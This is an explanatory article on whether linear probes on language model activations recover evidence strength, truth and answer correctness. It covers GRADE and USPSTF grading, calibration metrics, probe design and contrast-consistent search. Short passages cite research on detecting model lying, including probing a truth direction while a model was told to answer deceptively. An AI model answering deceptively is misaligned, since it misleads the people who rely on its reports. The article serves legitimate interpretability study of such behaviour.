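# Evidence strength inside language models and in what they say

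## Evidence strength, truth and confidence told apart

A language model is a computer program that continues text, one word or piece of a word at a time. To do so, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden activations, from the text it has received. Anyone with a copy of the model can inspect these activations, so researchers can search them for information that never appears in the model's answers. One example is evidence strength, meaning how well the available evidence supports a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Evidence strength matters to readers of medical summaries because a treatment backed by several large trials deserves more trust than one backed by a single small study. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested 22 models and found that a simple classifier recovered the grade of the evidence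 behind clinical claims from the activations, while the grades the models wrote when asked were no better than guesses.

How much that split means depends on exactly what the researcher compares. In ordinary talk, people can use "true", "well supported" and "I'm sure" interchangeably, but in a measurement these are separate quantities, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### From text to activations and back

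A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of often thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of earlier tokens, so in later layers the vector at the last word of a sentence depends on the whole sentence. These vectors, one for each token at each layer, are called hidden activations. From the final vector, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. A decoding rule picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw, and adds it to the text. The computation then repeats for the next token.

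Each step loses information. The activations hold thousands of numbers per token, while the text keeps only one token from a vocabulary of many thousands, so information in the activations may not reach the text. To test whether the activations contain a particular piece of information, researchers train a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that predicts a label from the activations while the model stays fixed.

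### One claim, five quantities

One example is the claim that combined hormone therapy (oestrogen plus progestin) after menopause lowers the risk of coronary heart disease. Doctors began to prescribe hormones after menopause in the 1940s, and by the 1990s no medication was more common. Then the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, compared the therapy with placebo and found a mix of risks and benefits. Its investigators concluded that the therapy is not a suitable way to prevent chronic disease. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) lists the therapy among 396 medical reversals, which are established practices that a randomised trial found to be no better than a prior or lesser standard of care. The review covered 3,017 reports of randomised trials, so about 13% of those trials overturned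 an established practice.

*Truth* is whether the claim is so. If the hormone claim is false now, it was false in 1990, when many doctors believed it. In *Hormone Therapy in Postmenopausal Persons* (2022), the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that grades preventive care, recommended against using the therapy to prevent chronic conditions. *USPSTF Recommends Against Hormone Therapy to Prevent Chronic Conditions in Postmenopausal Women*, an article by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that combined therapy increases the risk of coronary artery disease, a finding that bears directly on the claim.

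Researchers need evidence to label a claim true or false. Tayebi Arasteh labels a clinical claim true if it reflects the best current evidence, and labels every medical reversal false. But when Herrera-Perez and colleagues looked for systematic reviews to check their 396 reversals, they found reviews that confirmed 209, inconclusive reviews for 109, and no reviews for the other 78. The "false" labels in such a dataset are therefore judgements, and some are firmer than others.

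A popular treatment can have strong endorsements without strong evidence. Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues (2008), in *GRADE*, describe how organisations recommended hormone therapy for a decade because they believed that it substantially cut cardiovascular risk, although the data came from observational studies with inconsistent results. They argue that a rigorous rating system would have graded this evidence as very low in quality. The hormone case is probably not unusual among reversals, because Herrera-Perez and colleagues count a practice as established if guidelines contained it or if they could document its use outside a trial, however weak the earlier evidence was. Tayebi Arasteh nevertheless gives nearly all reversals "high" as their apparent grade before the overturning trial, and so obtains a group of claims with strong grades and false content. The idea behind the group is sound,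 since good evidence does sometimes mislead, but some of its members had prestige rather than the data that a high grade implies.

The other three quantities belong to a model and its answer. Suppose someone asks a model whether combined hormone therapy lowers coronary risk, and the model answers "No". The answer is correct, although the claim that the therapy lowers risk is false. The correctness of an answer and the truth of a claim are easy to confuse when one study trains a probe on true and false statements and another trains one on right and wrong answers.

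*The probability that the model's answer is correct* is easiest to read as a frequency. If this model gets 80 of 100 comparable questions right, the probability is 0.8. That figure depends on which questions count as comparable and on the model, since a weaker model may get only 0.6 on the same questions with the same medical evidence.

*Output probability* is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. If the logit is 3 for "No" and 1 for "Yes", softmax over the two gives "No" a probability of e³ / (e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute it this way for questions with fixed options, but they warn against treating the result as the truth about the model's uncertainty. The calculation is harder for free text, because "No", "It does not" and "The trials found no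 such benefit" are different strings of tokens with the same meaning. There they use semantic entropy. They sample five answers, group them by meaning with the help of a second model, and compute an uncertainty score from the probabilities of the groups. Higher entropy means lower confidence.

*Stated confidence* is the confidence that the model expresses in its text. Zhang and colleagues ask for a number from 0 (no belief in the answer) to 10 (full confidence) and divide it by ten. The model in the example might well write "10", which would give it a stated confidence of 1.0, an output probability of 0.88 and a record of 0.8 on similar questions. Stated confidence can differ from the output probability because the model produces the "10" as another token, through a further round of logits and softmax, and no part of the mechanism copies the earlier probability into it.

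In text, the counterpart of evidence strength is the stated grade, the label such as "low" or "high" that a model gives when asked how strong the evidence is. A model could reasonably grade the evidence for a coronary benefit as very low and also say it is certain that the answer is "No". So finding "weak evidence" in the activations with a probe while the text is confident does not by itself show a discrepancy. Showing one requires comparing measures of the same thing, either the stated grade with a probe for the grade or stated confidence with a probe for correctness.

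### The weight of evidence and its balance

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of the evidence from its weight. The balance is how far the evidence favours one conclusion over another, which a probability expresses. The weight is how much relevant evidence there is. A new observation may raise, lower or not change the probability, but on Keynes's view it always adds weight.

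For a coin that has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses and a coin that has never been tossed, the sensible probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5, but the first figure rests on far more evidence. This difference affects how much each probability changes when more evidence arrives. If every possible bias of a coin is treated as equally likely at the outset, the probability of heads after any run of tosses is (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the probability rises to 511/1,012, about 0.505, for the first coin and to 11/12, about 0.92, for the second.

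Medical graders describe in words the kind of stability that the first coin has. In the USPSTF's *Grade Definitions*, certainty is high when consistent results from well-conducted studies make it unlikely that future studies will strongly affect the conclusion. It is moderate when new information could change the size or direction of the effect enough to alter the conclusion, and low when the evidence is too limited or flawed to assess the effect on health.

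A language model's output probability is a single number between 0 and 1, and so is its stated confidence in the usual format. Neither number shows how much evidence it is based on. A model that gave 50% for both coins would be right, but its reader could not tell which coin's 50% came from a record. Better calibration would not help, so a reader who wants to know the strength of the evidence has to ask for it separately.

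### How GRADE and the USPSTF grade evidence

Most medical guideline writers who rate evidence formally use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system that an informal group of researchers began to develop in 2000. Its four levels of certainty are high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Raters then lower the rating for any of five faults: risk of bias in the studies, imprecision, inconsistency between results, indirectness, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can also raise it for features that strengthen the case, such as a very large effect or one that grows with the dose.

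Indirectness is the fault that most needs an example, and the list of reversals has a good one. Compression stockings became widely used to prevent blood clots after a trial in 2000, and national guidelines recommended them for stroke patients, although hardly any trial had studied people who had just had a stroke. A trial of about 2,500 such patients, published in 2009, found clots in 10% of those with thigh-length stockings and 10.5% of those without. Adverse events occurred in 5% of those with stockings and 1% of those without.

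According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, the four levels describe how certain raters are that the true effect lies on one side of a particular threshold, or within a particular range. That definition appears to concern the balance of the evidence, but raters judge certainty mostly by its weight, using the number, design and agreement of the studies. If too few patients took part, they may lower the rating even when the effect is very large and its confidence interval is clear of every threshold.

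How certain the evidence is depends on the threshold reviewers choose. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pooled analysis of trials in which corticosteroids for pneumonia prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 52. Reviewers who ask whether the drugs reduce deaths at all have no reason to mark the evidence down for imprecision, because the whole interval lies on the side of benefit. Reviewers who ask whether the drugs save an important number of lives, and set the threshold at 10 per 1,000, must mark it down because the interval reaches below 10. With a threshold of 5, they would leave the rating alone. The same data can therefore give high certainty for one claim and moderate certainty for a very similar one.

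Raters also grade the evidence for each outcome separately. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains that the quality of evidence often varies between outcomes, and that an overall rating is usually the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the decision. Hormone therapy shows why separate ratings are necessary. According to Public Citizen, the USPSTF's review linked it to fewer fractures and less diabetes, but also to more strokes, blood clots and dementia. A GRADE rating therefore applies to a body of systematically collected evidence about one comparison and one outcome, in relation to one threshold. The sentence "hormone therapy benefits women after menopause" leaves most of these details open, so strictly it has no GRADE rating. Anyone who grades single sentences for a dataset has to fill in the missing details by some rule, and a model given only the sentence has to guess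 that rule.

The USPSTF rates certainty on three levels instead of four, with the help of six critical appraisal questions that resemble the GRADE criteria. Its familiar letter grades are another matter. The USPSTF arrives at a letter by combining certainty with the size of the net benefit, that is, benefits minus harms:

| Certainty of net benefit | Substantial benefit | Moderate benefit | Small benefit | Zero or negative benefit |
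|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | B | C | D |
| Moderate | B | B | C | D |
| Low | I | I | I | I |

"I" stands for insufficient evidence. The grades in the top row run from A to D, all with high certainty. A grade of C can rest on better evidence than a grade of B. The hormone recommendation is a D because the panel had moderate certainty, the minimum for that grade, that the therapy brings no net benefit.

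Tayebi Arasteh turns the letters into a four-level evidence grade, with A as high, B as moderate, C as low, and both D and I as very low. This grade is a reasonable measure of how strongly the evidence favours offering a service, which fits the definition of evidence strength as support for a claim. It works less well as a measure of how good the evidence is, which fits GRADE's certainty, because it puts services that trials have shown to be useless or harmful in the same class as services that nobody has studied properly. A probe trained on such labels can't be expected to separate support from certainty any better than the labels do.

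### Ranking and calibration

Researchers mostly use three measures to compare a score with the facts, whether the score comes from a probe or from a model's text.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two classes. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. If a model gives three correct answers with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with 0.7 and 0.3, there are six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, which often appears as 50 because many papers multiply AUROC by 100. With four evidence grades, researchers commonly compute an AUROC for each grade against the other three and average the results.

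That average ignores the order of the grades, so classifying a high-grade claim as moderate counts as the same error as classifying it as very low. Spearman rank correlation accounts for order by replacing both lists of values with their ranks and measuring how well the ranks agree, from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for the same order, with 0 for no relation. For example, if four claims have the grades very low, low, moderate and high, and a probe scores them 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the true ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the probe's are 1, 3, 2, 4. When there are no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a claim's two ranks and n is the number of claims. Here the squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

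Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The expected calibration error is measured by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging those gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, half with a stated confidence of 0.95 and half with 0.90. It gets 40 of the first 50 right, for an accuracy of 0.8 and a gap of 0.15. It gets only 10 of the other 50 right, for an accuracy of 0.2 and a gap of 0.70. The expected calibration error is the average of 0.15 and 0.70, or 0.425, which is very poor.

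The confidence numbers rank the same 100 answers quite well. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,600 of them, the two tie in 800, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in only 100. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 2,000/2,500, or 0.80. The numbers are therefore fairly useful for deciding which answers to check first, even though a reader who took the 0.90 at face value would be wrong four times out of five.

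Real models show milder versions of this. Zhang and colleagues point out that stated confidence can correlate strongly with output probability and still be too high at every level. In their tests, models further trained to follow instructions had a slightly higher correlation between the two than their base models (0.172 against 0.118, just short of statistical significance). Their stated confidence was clearly worse calibrated, with an error of 0.287 against 0.191.

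Bad calibration is much easier to fix than bad ranking. In the example with 100 answers, someone who knows the model's record can read every 0.95 as 0.8 and every 0.90 as 0.2, which brings the calibration error to zero and leaves the AUROC unchanged. But if a model writes 0.5 beside every answer and gets half of them right, its calibration error is already zero and its AUROC is 0.5. Reinterpreting the number cannot separate that model's right answers from its wrong ones.

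## How a linear probe reads a quantity from hidden activations

Researchers can test a probe's score for ranking and calibration, as they can a stated confidence, but the score depends on choices they make when building the probe. Tayebi Arasteh's procedure for the evidence grade is a typical example.

### From labelled claims to a tested probe

The procedure starts with 20,611 clinical claims, each with an evidence grade. A model with fixed weights processes each claim once, and a program saves the vector at the claim's last token, the only one that can depend on the whole claim. Tayebi Arasteh saved this vector at every layer because nobody knows in advance which layer will make a label easiest to read. Each layer also computes several intermediate vectors, so choosing a layer doesn't fully specify which vector to use. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*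 (2026) reports substantially larger gains from choosing the layer and the component within it together than from choosing the layer alone.

The claims are then split into 14,425 for training, 3,093 for validation and 3,093 for testing. Tayebi Arasteh fitted a probe for each layer on the training claims, picked the layer whose probe did best on the validation claims, and reported that probe's result on the test claims. Picking the layer on the test claims would let chance inflate the reported result. For example, suppose a label is pure noise and the AUROC at each of 80 layers scatters around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the layers were independent, the best of them would reach about 0.524 on average, which could be mistaken for a weak signal.

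The danger was slight in this study because decoding improved over roughly the lowest third of the layers and then stayed flat. That flatness also makes the "best" layer a poor guide to where a model stores the grade. The best layer was 96% of the way up in Qwen3-0.6B and 36% of the way up in the larger Qwen3-4B. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) makes a similar point about probes that score perfectly at several layers, where the layer picked as best depends on how the software breaks ties.

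Held-out data must also be independent of the training data, and a random split does not guarantee that. In the Alignment Forum discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a reader asked why some probes had scored below 50% on a two-way choice. The experimenter had randomly split 3,000 statements about cities. Half were negations of the other half, so each word appeared equally often in true and false statements. If most of the true statements about India landed in the training set, most of the false ones landed in the test set, and a probe that had learned to associate India with true statements did worse than chance. Related claims on both sides of a split can also raise a score. Tayebi Arasteh removed duplicate texts, but claims on the same topic could still appear in both the training and test sets.

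### Three ways to fit a probe

Fitting the probe produces a vector of weights, w, with one weight for each number in the activation vector h. The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds the products to get w·h. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and w·h measures how far an activation lies along it.

*Logistic regression* turns that sum into a probability. For a label with two values,

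P(y = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where b is a constant. The fitting procedure looks for the w and b that make the training labels most probable, minus a penalty proportional to the squared length of w. With thousands of weights, a probe could otherwise fit accidents of the training set. For four evidence grades there are four weight vectors, the rows of a matrix A, and softmax(Ah + b) gives a probability for each grade.

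To get one number from the four probabilities, Tayebi Arasteh computes an expected rank, s(h) = Σ rₖ pₖ(h), where rₖ is the rank of grade k and pₖ(h) its probability. Let the ranks run from 1 for very low to 4 for high. If a probe assigns a claim the probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in that order, then

s = 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.2,

a little above low. The score is convenient for ordering claims, but it treats the steps between grades as equal and discards the probe's uncertainty. A claim with a 0.6 probability of very low and 0.4 of high also scores 2.2, although the probe considers "low" impossible.

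*Ridge regression* predicts the rank directly. It minimises Σ(rᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ|w|², where rᵢ is the rank of claim i, hᵢ is its activation vector, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Once the data are centred on zero, the solution is w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀr, where the rows of H are the activation vectors and I is the identity matrix.

The *difference in means* needs no optimisation. To find a direction for truth, average the activations of the true claims, average those of the false claims, and subtract:

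w = mean(h | true) − mean(h | false).

Tayebi Arasteh used logistic regression for all the results on decoding the grade, ridge regression to find a single grade direction, and the difference in means to find a truth direction. The paper cites earlier work that found difference-in-means directions to be the most closely tied to model behaviour.

These methods can give very different directions for the same label and data. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, h = (y + 3n, n), where y is +1 for true claims and −1 for false ones, and n is standard normal noise unrelated to truth. The average is (1, 0) for true claims and (−1, 0) for false ones, so the difference in means points along the first number. Ridge regression with a very light penalty gives (1, −3), which cancels the noise because y + 3n − 3n = y. Its AUROC is 1, compared with about 0.68 for the difference in means. The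 cosine of the angle between two directions, w·v / (|w||v|), is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Here it is 1/√10, or about 0.32, which corresponds to an angle of about 72 degrees.

The direction a probe finds also depends on how the data is prepared. Researchers often divide each number in the activations by its standard deviation before fitting. Converting the weights back to the original scale divides them by those same standard deviations, so numbers that hardly vary can end up with the largest weights. In one of Jiang's models, the resulting direction captured no more of the activations' variation than a random direction did.

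### Why linear probes work in transformers

A linear probe can recover useful information from the middle of a transformer with a weighted sum, even though transformers, the networks behind most current language models, are deep and nonlinear. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, attribute this to how the parts of a transformer exchange information. Each layer adds its output to a running vector. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, multiplies that vector by a fixed matrix, and so does the last step, which produces the logits.

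Suppose a later part of the model gets a property, say "this is about France", from the hidden activation h through such a matrix W. It receives a weighted sum φ·(Wh), which equals w·h for w = Wᵀφ. If this value must be the same for every context about France, the activations for any two such contexts can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The relevant information therefore lies in the same subspace in every context, and a linear probe can find it there.

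Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on its activations reached only about 20%. In some runs the model still arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe then succeeded too.

The theorem is close to true by definition, because it covers "communicable" features, which must be recoverable by a linear map to count as communicable. It gives no reason to think that evidence strength is one of them. Saurez and colleagues also exclude information that acts through nonlinear steps, such as the comparison that sets how much attention draws from each token. If part of a model reads a property through a matrix, a probe can read it too. But a probe can also read properties that the model doesn't use, so the theorem doesn't support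 the conclusion that people who train probes usually want, which is that the model uses whatever a probe can read.

### Decodable, represented, used

A property is decodable if a probe predicts it better than chance on held-out data. Researchers find the chance level by shuffling the labels and fitting the probe again. The evidence grade was decodable in Tayebi Arasteh's study, where the median AUROC across models was 71.8 with the real grades and 44.8 with shuffled ones (guessing gives 50). But a shuffled-label test mainly catches overfitting and evaluation mistakes, and a probe can pass it even if the model never computed the label.

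In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, an early language model, for each word's part of speech, using 45 possible tags. They then created what they call a control task by assigning a random tag to every word in the vocabulary, so that "dog", for example, had the same meaningless tag wherever it occurred. ELMo cannot have computed these tags, yet a linear probe got 71.2% of them right, because the activations identify the word and the probe memorises its tag.

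| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Selectivity is the gap between the two accuracies. The more flexible probe was 0.1 percentage points more accurate on the real tags but lost most of its selectivity, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also changes which layer looks best. A probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

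*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes Hewitt and Liang's assumption that a representation cannot contain random labels, which they rely on to attribute the control score to the probe alone. The objection has some merit, since the activations do encode word identity, and word identity determines the random tag. But ELMo did not compute the tags, whether or not the probe alone accounts for the 71.2%.

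The clinical grades come close to this case. Of the 20,611 graded claims, 19,870 come from Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database of randomised trials. Tayebi Arasteh ranks the collection by a risk-of-bias score and grades claims from the top band of trials moderate, the middle band low and the bottom band very low. The model receives one sentence about a trial's findings and has no access to the other trials' scores, so it cannot have computed the band. It might still detect signs of rigour in the sentence, but a probe could equally learn that certain drugs or diseases appear in better-run trials.

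Giving each claim its own random grade would not expose this shortcut, because every claim in the collection is unique and memorised grades don't help with new ones. A control has to preserve whatever shortcut the probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used such a control on a different task, where states early in a chain of reasoning succeeded more often than late ones. It shuffled the success labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so they had detected more than position. For clinical claims, the equivalent would be to shuffle grades within each topic.

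A more direct check is to compare the probe with a text-only baseline, a classifier trained on the words alone, often on word counts that give rare words extra weight. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model added anything to the words. On the clinical claims, the word-count baseline did better than the probe on activations.

A model *represents* a property if it has computed the property and holds it in a reasonably stable form. One way to check such a claim is to compare the model with a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish, describes a probe that predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, a language model, with random weights. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear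 Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains that this can happen because almost any smooth function of the input can be written as a weighted sum of enough random nonlinear features. In the paper's simulation, probes on a random network recovered two underlying quantities almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide.

They propose also predicting the activations from the property. In a network trained to output the two quantities, with a penalty on large weights, the quantities accounted for nearly all the variation in the activations, compared with about a fifth in the random network. This is a demanding standard for a language model, whose activations have to represent much more than any one property. A transfer test, which Kutluozen and colleagues also recommend, is easier to apply because it only requires training the probe in one domain and testing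 it in another. The grade probes' performance fell to chance when Tayebi Arasteh tested them on a grading framework absent from their training data.

Comparison with a random network does not settle every case, because training can also make labels decodable that have no obvious use. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* describes an experiment that put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities and probed the model LLaMA-2-13B for whether a statement had exactly one of two features, the prefix "Alice:" and the word "not". The probe was nearly perfect, although the experimenter saw no natural use for this combination. Readers offered several explanations. Combining other features with "not" may be how a model captures the effect of a negation, or a model may compute many combinations early on because it can't tell which ones it will need. It may also compute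 each of the two features slightly differently when the other is present, which would let a probe detect the combination even if the model had no use for it. One reader tried a similar test on a different model, with the sentiment of product reviews in place of "not", and reached at most 75%. A probe can reach that by classifying three of the four pairings of the features correctly, so the effect may not be universal.

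A failed probe can also mislead, because the model may encode the information in a different form from the one the probe tests. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation means little unless it specifies the model, the layer, the property and the dataset.

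Testing whether a model *uses* a property requires a causal intervention. Steering replaces h with h + αmŵ, where ŵ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, m is the average length of activation vectors at that layer and α is the strength of the push. Because a large enough push in any direction disturbs the output, the result needs to be compared with pushes in random directions. In Tayebi Arasteh's test, pushing along the grade direction changed stated certainty no more than pushing in random directions did.

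Erasure is meant to remove information from an activation. Its simplest form, h − (ŵ·h)ŵ, removes the activation's component along the probe's direction, but Jiang shows that this often removes no information. If an activation holds the label twice, h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read the label perfectly. The model may or may not fail, depending on which copy it uses, but either way the experiment doesn't show whether the model depends on the label. In a small transformer that tracked the depth of nested brackets, deleting the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, while a refitted probe still scored 1.000.

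Jiang's remedy is to keep deleting directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the damage with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, this reduced relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, compared with under 3% for random directions. The single-direction test had made some of the same representations look unused.

A probe's direction can also mix information that the model uses with information that it ignores. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned set of 16,384. Only 12 directions were among both the 100 most aligned with the probe and the 100 to which the model's "True" or "False" answer was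 most sensitive. Deleting shared directions flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting directions that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. In one set of 800 statements, nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False", so the deletions influenced the answer without making the model more honest.

Even when probes work on several models, the directions they find can influence some models' predictions more than others'. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that a word's category could be decoded in four models, but in Qwen3 14B the directions only weakly influenced the words the model predicted.

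### What a cosine near zero shows

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost at right angles. The cosine between them averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions. For d = 4,096, a common vector length in models of about eight billion parameters, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.031 and 0.031. Researchers sometimes compare two probes by the angle between their directions and take a right angle as a sign that the model keeps the two properties apart, but unrelated directions would usually give almost the same result. Lee and colleagues note that this observation weakened earlier claims that language models store independent concepts at right angles.

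Tayebi Arasteh reports a cosine of 0.000 between the grade and truth directions on data where grade and truth are statistically independent, and 0.012 on the full collection, where they are strongly associated. Both values are typical of random pairs of directions. The two directions were also computed by different methods, ridge regression for grade and a difference in means for truth. In the two-number example, those methods gave directions 72 degrees apart for the same label. If the noise in that example had been ten times as large as the label instead of three times, the cosine between the two directions would have been about 0.1.

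Two readings can be correlated even when the cosine between their directions is near zero. In the two-number example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but their readings, y + 3n and n, have a correlation of 0.95 because both include the noise n. This also happened in the full clinical collection, where the grade direction predicted whether a claim was true with an AUROC of 84.2 even though the cosine was 0.012. On the balanced data, the AUROC fell to 50.4, about chance. That drop is better evidence that grade and truth are separate, and the cosine adds very little to it, though the drop covers only two of the four grades.

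Tayebi Arasteh also compared grade directions across frameworks and found that the direction fitted on two of them was no better aligned with the third's than a random direction was. Because both directions were fitted to evidence grade, this result shows that a cosine near zero is not enough to prove two properties distinct.

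## Probes for true statements and for correct answers

Researchers trained probes for truth several years before anyone trained one for evidence grades, and their disputes show what such a probe can detect instead of its target. Some researchers label statements that they show to the model, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", whose truth doesn't depend on the model. Others label the model's own answers as correct or incorrect, so the labels change with the model.

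### Statements shown to the model

Azaria and Mitchell set the pattern for these probes in their 2023 paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. As Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) describe the experiment in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, roughly half of them false, and ran them through Facebook's OPT-6.7B model. Their probe was a small nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the experiment on the larger LLaMA 30B and got accuracies from 69% on elements to 97% on capital cities, though the capitals overlapped heavily with the statements about cities.

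Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one explanation of why a program trained to continue text would separate true statements from false ones. They trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements appear next to other true statements and false ones next to false ones. Distinguishing the two kinds of passage helps a model predict the next words. The network memorised individual facts within a few training steps, and only much later began to separate true statements from false ones along a direction in its activations.

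If large models acquire a truth direction in this way, the direction reflects which other statements a statement tends to appear with in the training text. This matches truth only to the extent that reliable sources avoid false claims, and they sometimes make them, as the decade of recommendations for hormone therapy shows.

### Contrast-consistent search

Training on labels also limits a probe to questions that people can already answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

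The method starts from a list of yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes each question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model processes both versions, and a program saves the activation at the last token of each. The two activations differ because one version is true and the other false, but also because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove the second difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. A linear probe then turns the two activations into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" version and the "No" version are true. Training looks for the probe that minimises the average of

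L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by answering 0.5 to everything. To prevent that, the second term, the confidence loss, squares the smaller of the two probabilities, which gives 0.25 when both are 0.5. Answering 0 to everything would make the confidence loss zero, but the consistency loss would then be 1. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.04 and the total is 0.05.

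After training, the answer to a question is "Yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5. The loss can't determine which end of the direction means "true", because a consistent probe with all its outputs reversed has the same loss. Burns and colleagues therefore scored both readings and reported the better one, so the method's accuracy can't be below 50%.

Across ten datasets and five models, contrast-consistent search averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2%, after an adjustment that balanced the two options, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also placed wrongly answered questions before the real one to induce errors. In UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, the accuracy of the answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. This result comes from one model, since most of the others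 answered as well as before. The probe's accuracy was only 61.7% on GPT-J, the only model in the study with the architecture that most chatbots now use.

Levinstein and Herrmann object that the loss doesn't single out truth. Suppose a probe detects what most people believe. Most people believe that the earth is not flat and disbelieve that it is flat, so the probe gives one statement a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0, and its loss is close to zero. The probe is wrong only about common misconceptions, and the training doesn't penalise those errors. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) raises a related problem with the subtraction step. Subtraction removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", which is the most prominent feature separating the two versions. The method then relies on the next most prominent feature being knowledge, which it may not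 be.

They also point out that the probe's outputs are not degrees of confidence. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards extremes even when the model is uncertain. A probe of this kind could at best show which side of a question the activations favour, not how strong the evidence is.

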